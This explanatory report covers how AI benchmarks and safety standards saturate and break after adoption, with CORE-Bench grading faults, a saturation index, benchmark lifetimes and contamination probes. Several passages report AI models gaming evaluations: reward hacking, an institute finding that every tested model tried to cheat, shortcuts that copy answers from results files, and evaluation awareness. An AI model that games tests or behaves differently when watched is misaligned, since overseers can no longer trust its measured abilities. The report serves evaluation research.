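# How AI Benchmarks and Safety Standards Saturate and Break After Adoption

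## What are AI benchmarks and safety standards, and in what ways do they fail?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A safety standard is a written requirement for safe development or use, set by a developer, a standards body or a law. Most safety standards need evidence of what a system can do, and benchmarks supply much of that evidence. Both tend to become less useful after people adopt them. A benchmark that separated strong systems from weak ones at its launch may give all the leading systems nearly the same score a year or two later, or turn out to contain wrong answers. A company may rewrite a safety commitment that outsiders had come to rely on.

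Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark* defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted. Once adopted, a benchmark can influence the direction of a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the deep learning revolution to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark.

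### From a task to a place on the leaderboard

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can rerun published research. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, with tools such as a command line, until it has finished a job. In each task, the agent gets the code and data behind one scientific paper and has to answer questions about the results, such as the accuracy of a neural network after its tenth round of training. At the hardest of three levels, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets no instructions beyond the paper's README file. It has to install the software, work out the right command, run it and find the answers in the output. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right.

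The test set is the collection of tasks that count toward the score. Siegel and colleagues took 90 papers from CodeOcean, a website that hosts research code and everything needed to run it, and divided them into 45 for developing agents and 45 for testing them.

The harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates it into two layers. One layer runs the test. In CORE-Bench, it starts every task on its own virtual machine, so that hundreds can run at once and no agent can tamper with the benchmark. The other layer, which many researchers call a scaffold, turns the model into an agent, so every score measures the model and the scaffold together.

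The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Siegel and colleagues reproduced each paper three times by hand and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. Their grader, a program, accepts any answer inside that range.

The last component is the leaderboard. Researchers at Princeton maintain one for several agent benchmarks, and its *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists the scaffold, model, accuracy and cost of each run. When the benchmark appeared in September 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In late November 2025, the Princeton team ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes how that score changed over the following week. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran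 the same model in a different scaffold, Claude Code, and the score rose to 78% at roughly half the cost. He also found faults in the grading. When three manual runs had given exactly the same number, the prediction interval had zero width, so the grader rejected answers over tiny decimal differences. Correcting nine faulty tasks raised the score to 95%.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, 78% and 95% within about a week without being retrained. Whether it outscored the older Claude Opus 4.1 also depended on the scaffold. Opus 4.1 led by 51% to 42% in CORE-Agent but trailed by 42% to 78% in Claude Code.

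Leaderboard readers usually want to know about a broader ability than the score measures. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the inference from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to a claim of strong reasoning ability. The general attribute in such a claim, here reasoning ability, is called a construct, and validity refers to whether the inference is justified. More questions and tighter statistics give a better estimate of performance on that kind of question, but they cannot justify the inference.

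### How benchmarks come to matter

Developers report benchmark scores when they launch a model. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. The benchmarks that developers report change over time. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Indian models have their strongest results on these two benchmarks. A benchmark can thus drop out of use at the frontier while other developers still depend on it, although a missing score proves little by itself, since a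 developer may omit it because of cost or positioning.

Buyers read benchmark scores too. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST describes automated benchmark evaluations as a common measurement tool and expects well-run ones to inform procurement. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of practitioners, found, however, that a poor score ruled a model out more often than a good score ruled it in. Researchers were content with a better score than last time, but people in product and policy work needed to know whether the system was good enough in absolute terms, which they could not learn from a ranking.

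Governments also rely on benchmarks. In conference slides on the saturation study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list Article 51 of the EU AI Act among the high-stakes decisions that benchmarks drive. Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk. They add that a fixed list of benchmarks in a regulation is especially vulnerable, because regulators often cannot update it as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. Some official texts now set conditions for the tests themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate both internal and external validity. External validity means that results carry over to real conditions. This summary of the Code comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by public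 bodies from nine countries and the EU.

### Three kinds of safety standard

The first kind is a developer's own framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protection. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Because the threshold is described in words, somebody has to choose tests that show whether a model has crossed it.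 Most companies combine several sorts of evidence, but METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

The best-known standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It tells an organisation how to assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records and audit itself. An auditor can certify a company under it without requiring any model to reach or stay below a particular score.

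The third kind is a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets developers decide how high to set those thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act, is more specific about measurement. Its risk tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one tier must be above any the model has reached.

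These differences affect how each kind can fail. A company can rewrite its own framework, but not a statute. It can also fully comply with a process standard even when the tests the standard relies on measure very little.

### The failures

Breakage is the discovery that a benchmark or standard does not support the claim for which people use it. The main forms, with an example of each, are these:

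- *Saturation*: top systems score near the ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Several frontier models have scored above 90 on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*.
- *Contamination*: test items, answers or close variants are in a model's training data. When OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its answer from the task's ID number alone, as Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* relates.
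- *Faulty items*: the question, the reference answer or the grader is wrong. Aspen Digital cites a finding that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level benchmark, had wrong or unsupportable answers.
- *Gaming*: somebody raises the score without raising the ability behind it; when the model itself does this, the term is reward hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, in a passage that Notes from the Circus quotes, that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.
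- *Loss of testability*: no available test can settle whether the claim is true. In June 2026 METR estimated how long a task, in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, got about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours depending on how it treated runs with cheating, and called none of these figures robust (Notes from the Circus gives all three).
- *Revision*: whoever set the standard changes what it demands. Google DeepMind's framework had reached version 3.0 by December 2025, little more than two years after the first company piloted such a policy, on METR's chronology.

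Revising a framework breaks it when the change removes a promise that others were relying on. Other revisions may close a gap, and most frameworks include notice from the start that they will be updated.

Besides cheating, tests can become unreliable because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model can have this awareness without stating it, and that measuring unstated awareness is still an open research problem.

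### Scores that are too low, and ceilings that mean something

Flaws in a benchmark can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the logs of strong agents on CORE-Bench Hard and found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong reference answers, malformed questions and requirements that no agent could meet. Such errors mostly lower scores. Another 20 tasks had shortcuts that raise scores. For instance, instead of reproducing a paper's results, an agent could copy the answer from a results file already included in the paper's materials. Both problems were hard to notice when agents were weaker, because an agent that cannot install the software never reaches the faulty grader or the shortcut.

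Faulty tasks can lower a score substantially. Kapoor reported nine faulty tasks out of 45, so a model that solved every valid task but failed those nine would score only 80%, a limit called the noise ceiling. Opus 4.5 scored 78% before the corrections, and a reader of the leaderboard would have assumed that about a fifth of the benchmark was still too hard for it. Anthropic describes a stranger case in tasks that METR used to measure time horizons. The instructions told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored the goal.

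Whether an inflated or a deflated score does more harm depends on the claim the score supports. A buyer loses money on an inflated score. For a capability threshold, a deflated score is more dangerous, because a developer may conclude that a model lacks a harmful ability that the test failed to detect.

After Nadgir and colleagues repaired CORE-Bench Hard, scores remained near the maximum. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new set, and several others solved 38. The 95% confidence interval for 38 out of 39 runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, so a one-task difference is almost no evidence that one agent is better than another. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its leading systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. If the systems are indistinguishable but well below that score, they call it stagnation, and a new kind of model may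 produce clear differences again.

Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues note that on a valid benchmark, it means the task can count as solved. This is arguably true of CORE-Bench. Scores stayed high after the repair and carried over to 19 tasks mostly from physics, engineering and economics, fields that the original benchmark covered little or not at all. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, people who worked with an agent also finished in less than half the time.

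However, the agents have mastered something narrower than the benchmark's purpose. Every paper in CORE-Bench came from a collection of code already known to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this selection bias and notes that in some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. Kapoor adds that the tasks exclude code that takes over 45 minutes to run and require only selected results. An agent could score 100% and still be unable to tell a paper that does not reproduce from one whose code it failed to run.

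Once a benchmark saturates, it can no longer measure further gains in ability. Anthropic observes that near the ceiling, a large gain in ability shows up as a small gain in score. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its own tests missed the improvement on longer tasks. Saturation is worse on a benchmark with known flaws because, in Akhtar and Reuel's view, it creates false confidence that a question about capability is closed. All of these cases look the same on the leaderboard. Establishing how meaningful the CORE-Bench scores were took log-reading, corrected tasks and new papers.

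Standards in cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, also fail after adoption, sometimes badly. But their claims are exact enough that someone who breaks a standard can usually prove it, and anyone else can check the proof.

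## How is saturation measured, and how fast does it come?

The best agents scored so close to perfect on the repaired CORE-Bench Hard that the benchmark clearly had little left to measure. Most cases are less clear. For example, the top five models might score within four points of each other on a few hundred questions, with the best at 85%. To say what share of benchmarks is saturated, or how long a benchmark usually lasts, researchers need a rule that gives the same result for a leaderboard no matter who applies it.

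The simplest way to define saturation is by a fixed score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which tracks the best scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025, treats a benchmark as saturated once frontier models pass 90%. But faulty items can put the noise ceiling below 90%, so models could stay at the highest attainable score for years without the benchmark ever counting as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues reject human performance as an alternative threshold because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because two models can both outscore people while still differing clearly from each other.

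Other rules use the gaps between models' scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also uses the standard deviation of scores among models from about the same date, which falls to zero as a benchmark saturates. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) divides the spread of the top five models on an old benchmark by their spread on a newer one. If the five models span 2 points on the old benchmark and 20 on the new one, the ratio is 0.1. Neither measure accounts for the length of the test, although a three-point gap means one or two answers on a test of 50 questions and 150 answers on a test of 5,000.

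### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues built an index that does allow for test length. It needs only the top five scores from a public leaderboard and the number of test items, and the calculation has four steps:

1. *Noise in one score.* A model's score would vary somewhat if it took another, equally hard set of questions. The usual estimate of this variation, the standard error, is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s, written as a fraction, on n items. The index replaces n with a smaller "effective" size, n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5. A test of 400 items then counts as 20 items, and a test of 10,000 as 100.
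2. *Noise in the gap.* The standard error of the difference between the first and fifth models is the square root of the sum of their two squared standard errors.
3. *Relative gap.* R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap.
4. *Index.* S = exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as they move apart.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if S is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

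Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 400 items and the fifth scores 89%. With α = 0.5, the effective size is 20 and the standard error of the gap is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11)/20), or about 0.093. Dividing the gap of 0.03 by this error gives an R of 0.32 and an S of 0.90, which is very high saturation. With the same scores but α = 1, all 400 items count, so the standard error falls to 0.021, R rises to 1.45 and S drops to 0.12, which is low saturation.

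S is this sensitive to α because R² grows in proportion to the effective size. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 therefore raises S to the power √n. With 400 items, that power is 20, so an S of 0.90 falls to 0.12.

Ordinary statistics would use α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks differ greatly in size, and with α = 1 the largest tests would have standard errors so small that they would rarely count as saturated. A stronger reason to use an α below 1 is that some noise does not shrink as a test gets longer. Changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard by 36 points, and adding more tasks would not have removed that difference. Still, the study does not show that total noise falls at the rate α = 0.5 implies.

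The choice matters for real benchmarks too. Akhtar and colleagues work through five cases, including LiveBench, a mixed test with regularly updated questions; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The last two columns of the table below apply their formulas with α = 1.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 | Gap in standard errors with α = 1 |
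|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

Under a common test, two scores differ if they are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. With every item counted, the first and fifth models' scores on LiveCodeBench differ by that test, even though the benchmark's saturation is high on the index. The first and fifth models' scores on MATH-500 do not differ, but that benchmark's saturation would be low on the index with α = 1.

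The second mismatch comes from the bins. If five models had exactly equal ability and their scores differed only by chance, the best and worst scores would still be about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, and a gap of that size gives S = 0.07. With α = 1, a benchmark that could not separate its top models at all would therefore usually land in the "low" bin. The bins make sense only with the reduced test size, and Akhtar and colleagues fitted them to the range of values they observed.

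The study also states the 1.96 rule, which conflicts with its labels. At the default setting, R for Humanity's Last Exam is 1.23, so under that rule the first- and fifth-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, yet the study describes the benchmark as strongly discriminative. Any S above about 0.02 means that the gap between those two ranks fails the 1.96 test.

S measures only how close the leading models are to each other, but the definition of saturation also requires them to be close to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model has always reached it. The level of the scores does affect the standard error, but because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%, the same gap between models gives a higher S near 50% than near 100%. In the example above, scores of 50% and 47% instead of 92% and 89% would raise S from 0.90 to 0.96.

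LiveBench has the highest S of the five benchmarks in the table, but its leading models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. A high S thus shows that the top scores are close together. Other evidence is needed to tell whether the task is nearly solved, the models are stuck or the remaining items are faulty.

The index takes little computing power, which may help it spread. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applied it to seven writing benchmarks on a laptop in seconds. Akhtar and colleagues caution, though, that scores from judges need their own estimates of noise. The caution is relevant to writing benchmarks because writing quality is usually a matter of judgement.

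### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks in developers' reports and kept those that had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure, text-only tasks and a reasonably current leaderboard, and that appeared in at least five reports. They then added benchmarks from highly cited papers and targeted searches to cover types such as multilingual tests, bringing the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, format and origin.

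Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues summarise as nearly half showing saturation. Fourteen of the 29 reached 0.9.

Their sensitivity check makes this figure look much less robust. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. The other 49 must have moved to lower bins, since a higher α can only lower S. Akhtar and colleagues write that most changes were between neighbouring bins, but three of the five benchmarks in the table above moved two or three bins.

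With α = 1, at most 13 of the 60 benchmarks (22%) would still count as saturated, compared with 48% at the default setting. For any test with at least a dozen items, S must be above 0.9 at the default setting to stay at 0.7 or more with α = 1. Only 14 benchmarks reach 0.9, and one of them, MATH-500, falls to 0.14. Setting α to 0 would raise the count.

The ranking of the benchmarks changes far less between the two settings than the number counted as saturated. The rank correlation is 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks have the most tightly packed leaders, but weak evidence that about half of them are saturated.

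Saturation rose only modestly with age, from 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old to 54.5% of those older than 60 months, and the average S rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend is not statistically significant on its own, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues modelled all the properties together. If the figures are roughly right, much of the bunching happens within the first two years.

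The comparison may understate the effect of age because it covers benchmarks at a single point in time. A benchmark that saturated years ago and dropped out of use was less likely to have a current leaderboard, and so less likely to be among the 60.

The other consistent predictor was test size. Larger tests appeared less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. In the worked example, S would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 if the benchmark grew from 400 to 1,600 items and every model kept its score. Larger tests do separate models more finely, but a regression of S on test size cannot show how much of the association is due to something other than the formula.

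Several properties that people expect to protect a benchmark made no clear difference:

- *Answer format.* Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests (31 and 28 benchmarks).
- *Language.* Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49.
- *Popularity.* Citations had no significant association with saturation once the analysis allowed for age.
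- *Templates.* Tests built from fixed sentence patterns did not differ significantly from the rest.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions the owner keeps secret. This is the claim most likely to influence policy, and their conference slides list the protective effect of private test sets as a myth. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to distinguish between secrecy halving the rate of saturation and having no effect. If exactly two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

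Private test sets are meant mainly to keep answers out of training data, so that a high score reflects ability. They could succeed at that and still saturate as models improve, with scores bunching at the top.

Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that developers repeatedly optimise against a fixed target until the differences between their models disappear, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. General progress would produce the same pattern, because models have had more time to improve since an older test was released.

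### Lifetimes since 2021

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, charted 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Akhtar and colleagues cite it as showing that saturation was already common and that scores on a popular benchmark typically climb soon after its release and then level off. The 2022 study had no numerical criterion for saturation, however, so its results cannot be compared with the 29 of 60 figure to show a trend.

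The table below shows how quickly five benchmarks approached saturation, and the changes that make their earlier and later results less comparable.

| Benchmark | Released | Earlier result | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | March 2021, as MATH | 6.9% (GPT-2, 2021) | 99.2% (o3, leaderboard of about late 2025) | Task set: the later score covers 500 problems chosen from MATH |
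| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4, 2023) | 87.7% (Grok 4, leaderboard of about late 2025) | Test conditions: original paper, then public leaderboard |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | Top five spread over 11.4 points (about late 2025) | On one evaluator's legacy list (October 2026) | Task set: that evaluator now uses a version called HLE-Diamond |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24.03% (best contest entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry, December 2026) | New entrants in the same contest |
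| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) | Newer model and different harness |

The figures for MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, come from Akhtar and colleagues. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 38.8% to 87.7% in about two years.

Humanity's Last Exam became a legacy test sooner than its saturation index suggested. It was the least saturated of the study's five worked cases, but by late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, listed it as a legacy evaluation on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. An evaluator may retire a test because of its cost or errors, so the list does not prove that all of these tests had saturated, but it does show how quickly the tests in use change. Terminal-Bench, which tests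 agents on command-line tasks, first appeared in April 2025, and eighteen months later the company's main index was using version 4.0.

The ARC results are the most recent and need the most care. ARC-AGI-2 asks a system to infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. Systems entered in the yearly contest must run without internet access. FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning team, reports that the team scored 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% mark needed for the grand prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, puts the previous year's winning score at 24.03%. The top four teams are thus within about six points of each other. A benchmark that Akhtar and colleagues could still cite as an example of durability was close to its ceiling before the end of the same year.

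ARC-AGI-3 places a system in an interactive environment where it must discover both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, about six months after the launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness. Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, but that run used a provider adapter, so the difference between the two scores does not reflect model progress alone. In the contest, Faisal gives the winner's score as 72.56%, and the third-placed team was about 13 points behind according to the margins in the press release, which suggests that the tasks still separate systems. Whether ARC-AGI-3 had saturated by December 2026 depends on which harness one takes as the standard.

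How saturated a benchmark looks also depends on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form families of four closely related items. A lenient rule rewards a model for succeeding at least once in four, while a strict rule requires success every time. The top five models all scored 100% under the lenient rule and between 80.5% and 92.4% under the strict one. Akhtar and colleagues' index, S, would be 1 under the lenient rule and about 0.48 under the strict one. Across a wider group of 12 models, strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, while lenient scores were all at least 98.5%.

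How long a benchmark takes to saturate therefore depends on its tasks, harness and scoring rule. A user who needs an AI system to work every time may still find many differences between models on a test that looks saturated under the usual scoring rule.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Short benchmark lifetimes make it hard to follow progress over several years. A test from 2021 is too easy to distinguish the models of 2026, and the models of 2021 would have scored near zero on a test from 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tries to solve this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind and explain it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.

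Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, D, and another for its slope, a, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is an S-shaped function of a × (C − D). It stays at the level of guessing (25% for questions with four options) when the model is far too weak for the benchmark, climbs steadily when capability roughly matches difficulty, and flattens out near 100% when the model is far too strong.

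Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks both follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve with a slope of 1, and that the old benchmark has difficulty 0. Model B scores 82% on the old benchmark and 18% on the new one, which puts B's capability at 1.5 and the new benchmark's difficulty at 3. Model A was tested only on the old benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. Model C was tested only on the new one and also scored 50%, so its capability is 3. C is therefore three units ahead of A, even though they have identical scores and no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

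The curve also shows why a saturated benchmark adds little to an estimate of a model's capability. In the middle of the curve, one extra unit of capability raises the score from 38% to 62%. A rise from 5 to 6 units above the benchmark's difficulty moves the score only from 99.3% to 99.8%, a difference that a single faulty item could hide. The estimate for a strong model therefore has to come mainly from tests it has not yet mastered.

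Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also used the scale to estimate that developers needed about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. In simulated data, the method could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. However, the simulation assumed a single breakpoint, and real progress may speed up gradually.

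The method's largest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* offers some evidence for this, since its eigenvalues imply that a single common factor accounts for about 82% of the variation in nine models' scores on SWE-bench, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. But nine models is a very small sample, and in a larger set of 34, SWE-bench scores explain only about half of the variation in GPQA scores. Two models with the same overall number may therefore differ considerably in coding or science.

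Linking old and new tests also requires models that score in the useful middle range on both. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing, which complicates comparisons over time. If most old benchmarks test factual knowledge and most new ones test coding agents, the scale may shift from measuring knowledge to measuring coding ability without any visible break in the curve.

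The gap between two models can depend on which benchmarks an index combines. In November 2026, Zvi noted in *AI #195*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable on Epoch's index but was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index.

Combining benchmarks cannot correct flaws in the individual scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that estimates vary with how people run each evaluation, and that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it overall. Optimising for several benchmarks at once also raises the model's estimated capability.

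## How can scores rise when the ability does not?

A benchmark score can rise above a model's ability even when developers are not optimising for the benchmark. Test items can slip into the training data, the answer key can be wrong, and a team can use the same test to choose its best system and to report that system's score.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for a test score to be a sound estimate of how a model would do on new items of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Training on test items violates the first condition. Choosing among many models by their test scores violates it too, because the chosen model then depends on the test data. A wrong answer key causes a different problem, because the score then measures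 agreement with the key rather than correctness.

### Contamination

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a test's items and always gets those right, and its true accuracy is p. Its expected score is then

score = c + (1 − c)p

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised 20% of a benchmark's items scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. Memorisation adds c(1 − p) to the score, where c is the share of items memorised and p is the true accuracy. That is 8 points here, but only 2 points for a model with a true accuracy of 90%. The same amount of contamination therefore raises weaker models' scores more and narrows the gap between models.

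Memorisation can change the order of models only if some have memorised a larger share of the test than others. The contaminated model above, at 68%, would outrank a clean model with a true accuracy of 65%.

The formula covers only memorised items. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination:

- *Direct*: the items themselves are in the training data, in any wording.
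- *Derivative*: the training data include the documents from which the authors wrote the items, such as the published case reports behind a private medical test.
- *Temporal*: the item asks for a prediction, but the outcome was known before training ended.
- *Distributional*: the items are new, but they follow a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- *Acquired*: the model finds the answers during the test, for example on the web.

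Keeping a test secret prevents only direct contamination. In an audit of 41 documents, mostly evaluation papers and developers' releases, none addressed all five kinds. The audit's detailed counts are not very reliable, though, because the median agreement between two outside coders who classified the documents was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How researchers look for it

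Anyone with the training data can search it for test items, usually by looking for shared runs of words (n-grams). This search misses rephrased or translated items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score to GPT-4's level.

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can test what the model recalls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a preprint from Xinxu AI and GAIR, did this for 20 benchmarks and four base models, which are language models not yet tuned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other test questions, with the options and correct answers. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched the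 original, apart from capitalization and spacing.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval this way, including a typing error in one of them. The researchers then recalculated every model's average over the 20 benchmarks with all leaked items marked wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
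|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

This is very strong evidence that ERNIE saw the test items, but much weaker evidence that it is the worst of the four. Marking leaked items wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them. In the earlier example, this marking would turn a true accuracy of 60% into a score of 48%.

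A fairer check is to compare ERNIE's accuracy on leaked items with its accuracy on the rest, which can be calculated from the published figures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counting the leaked items (80.1% of the total) as wrong lowered its score from 91.21 to 17.21. It therefore solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the same calculation gives 99% and 97%. Either ERNIE could have solved most of the leaked items without having seen them, or it had also memorised many items that the probe did not detect.

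The probe can miss items because it does not accept paraphrases, and according to the preprint, finding no matches does not prove that the training data is clean. ERNIE's figure for HumanEval+ is only 6.1%, although that benchmark reuses HumanEval's problems with more tests. A likely reason is that HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions, so a model that recites the original ones does not produce a match.

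Probes for contamination can also raise false alarms. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other even without having trained on the pair. All four models "reproduced" 12.6% to 14.4% of it. Angulo and colleagues conclude that probing cannot rule out contamination in models whose weights are secret, and that an honest report will often list it as "unknown".

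A model can also recall the grader's hidden rules. The preprint repeated an earlier test by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements in nine of them that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When separately asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the permitted range of each voice in a Bach-style chorale, although the task had never mentioned those ranges.

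An automatic judge identified these cases, and a model might know conventional vocal ranges from music theory. The original report has stronger evidence, because when Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following that rule.

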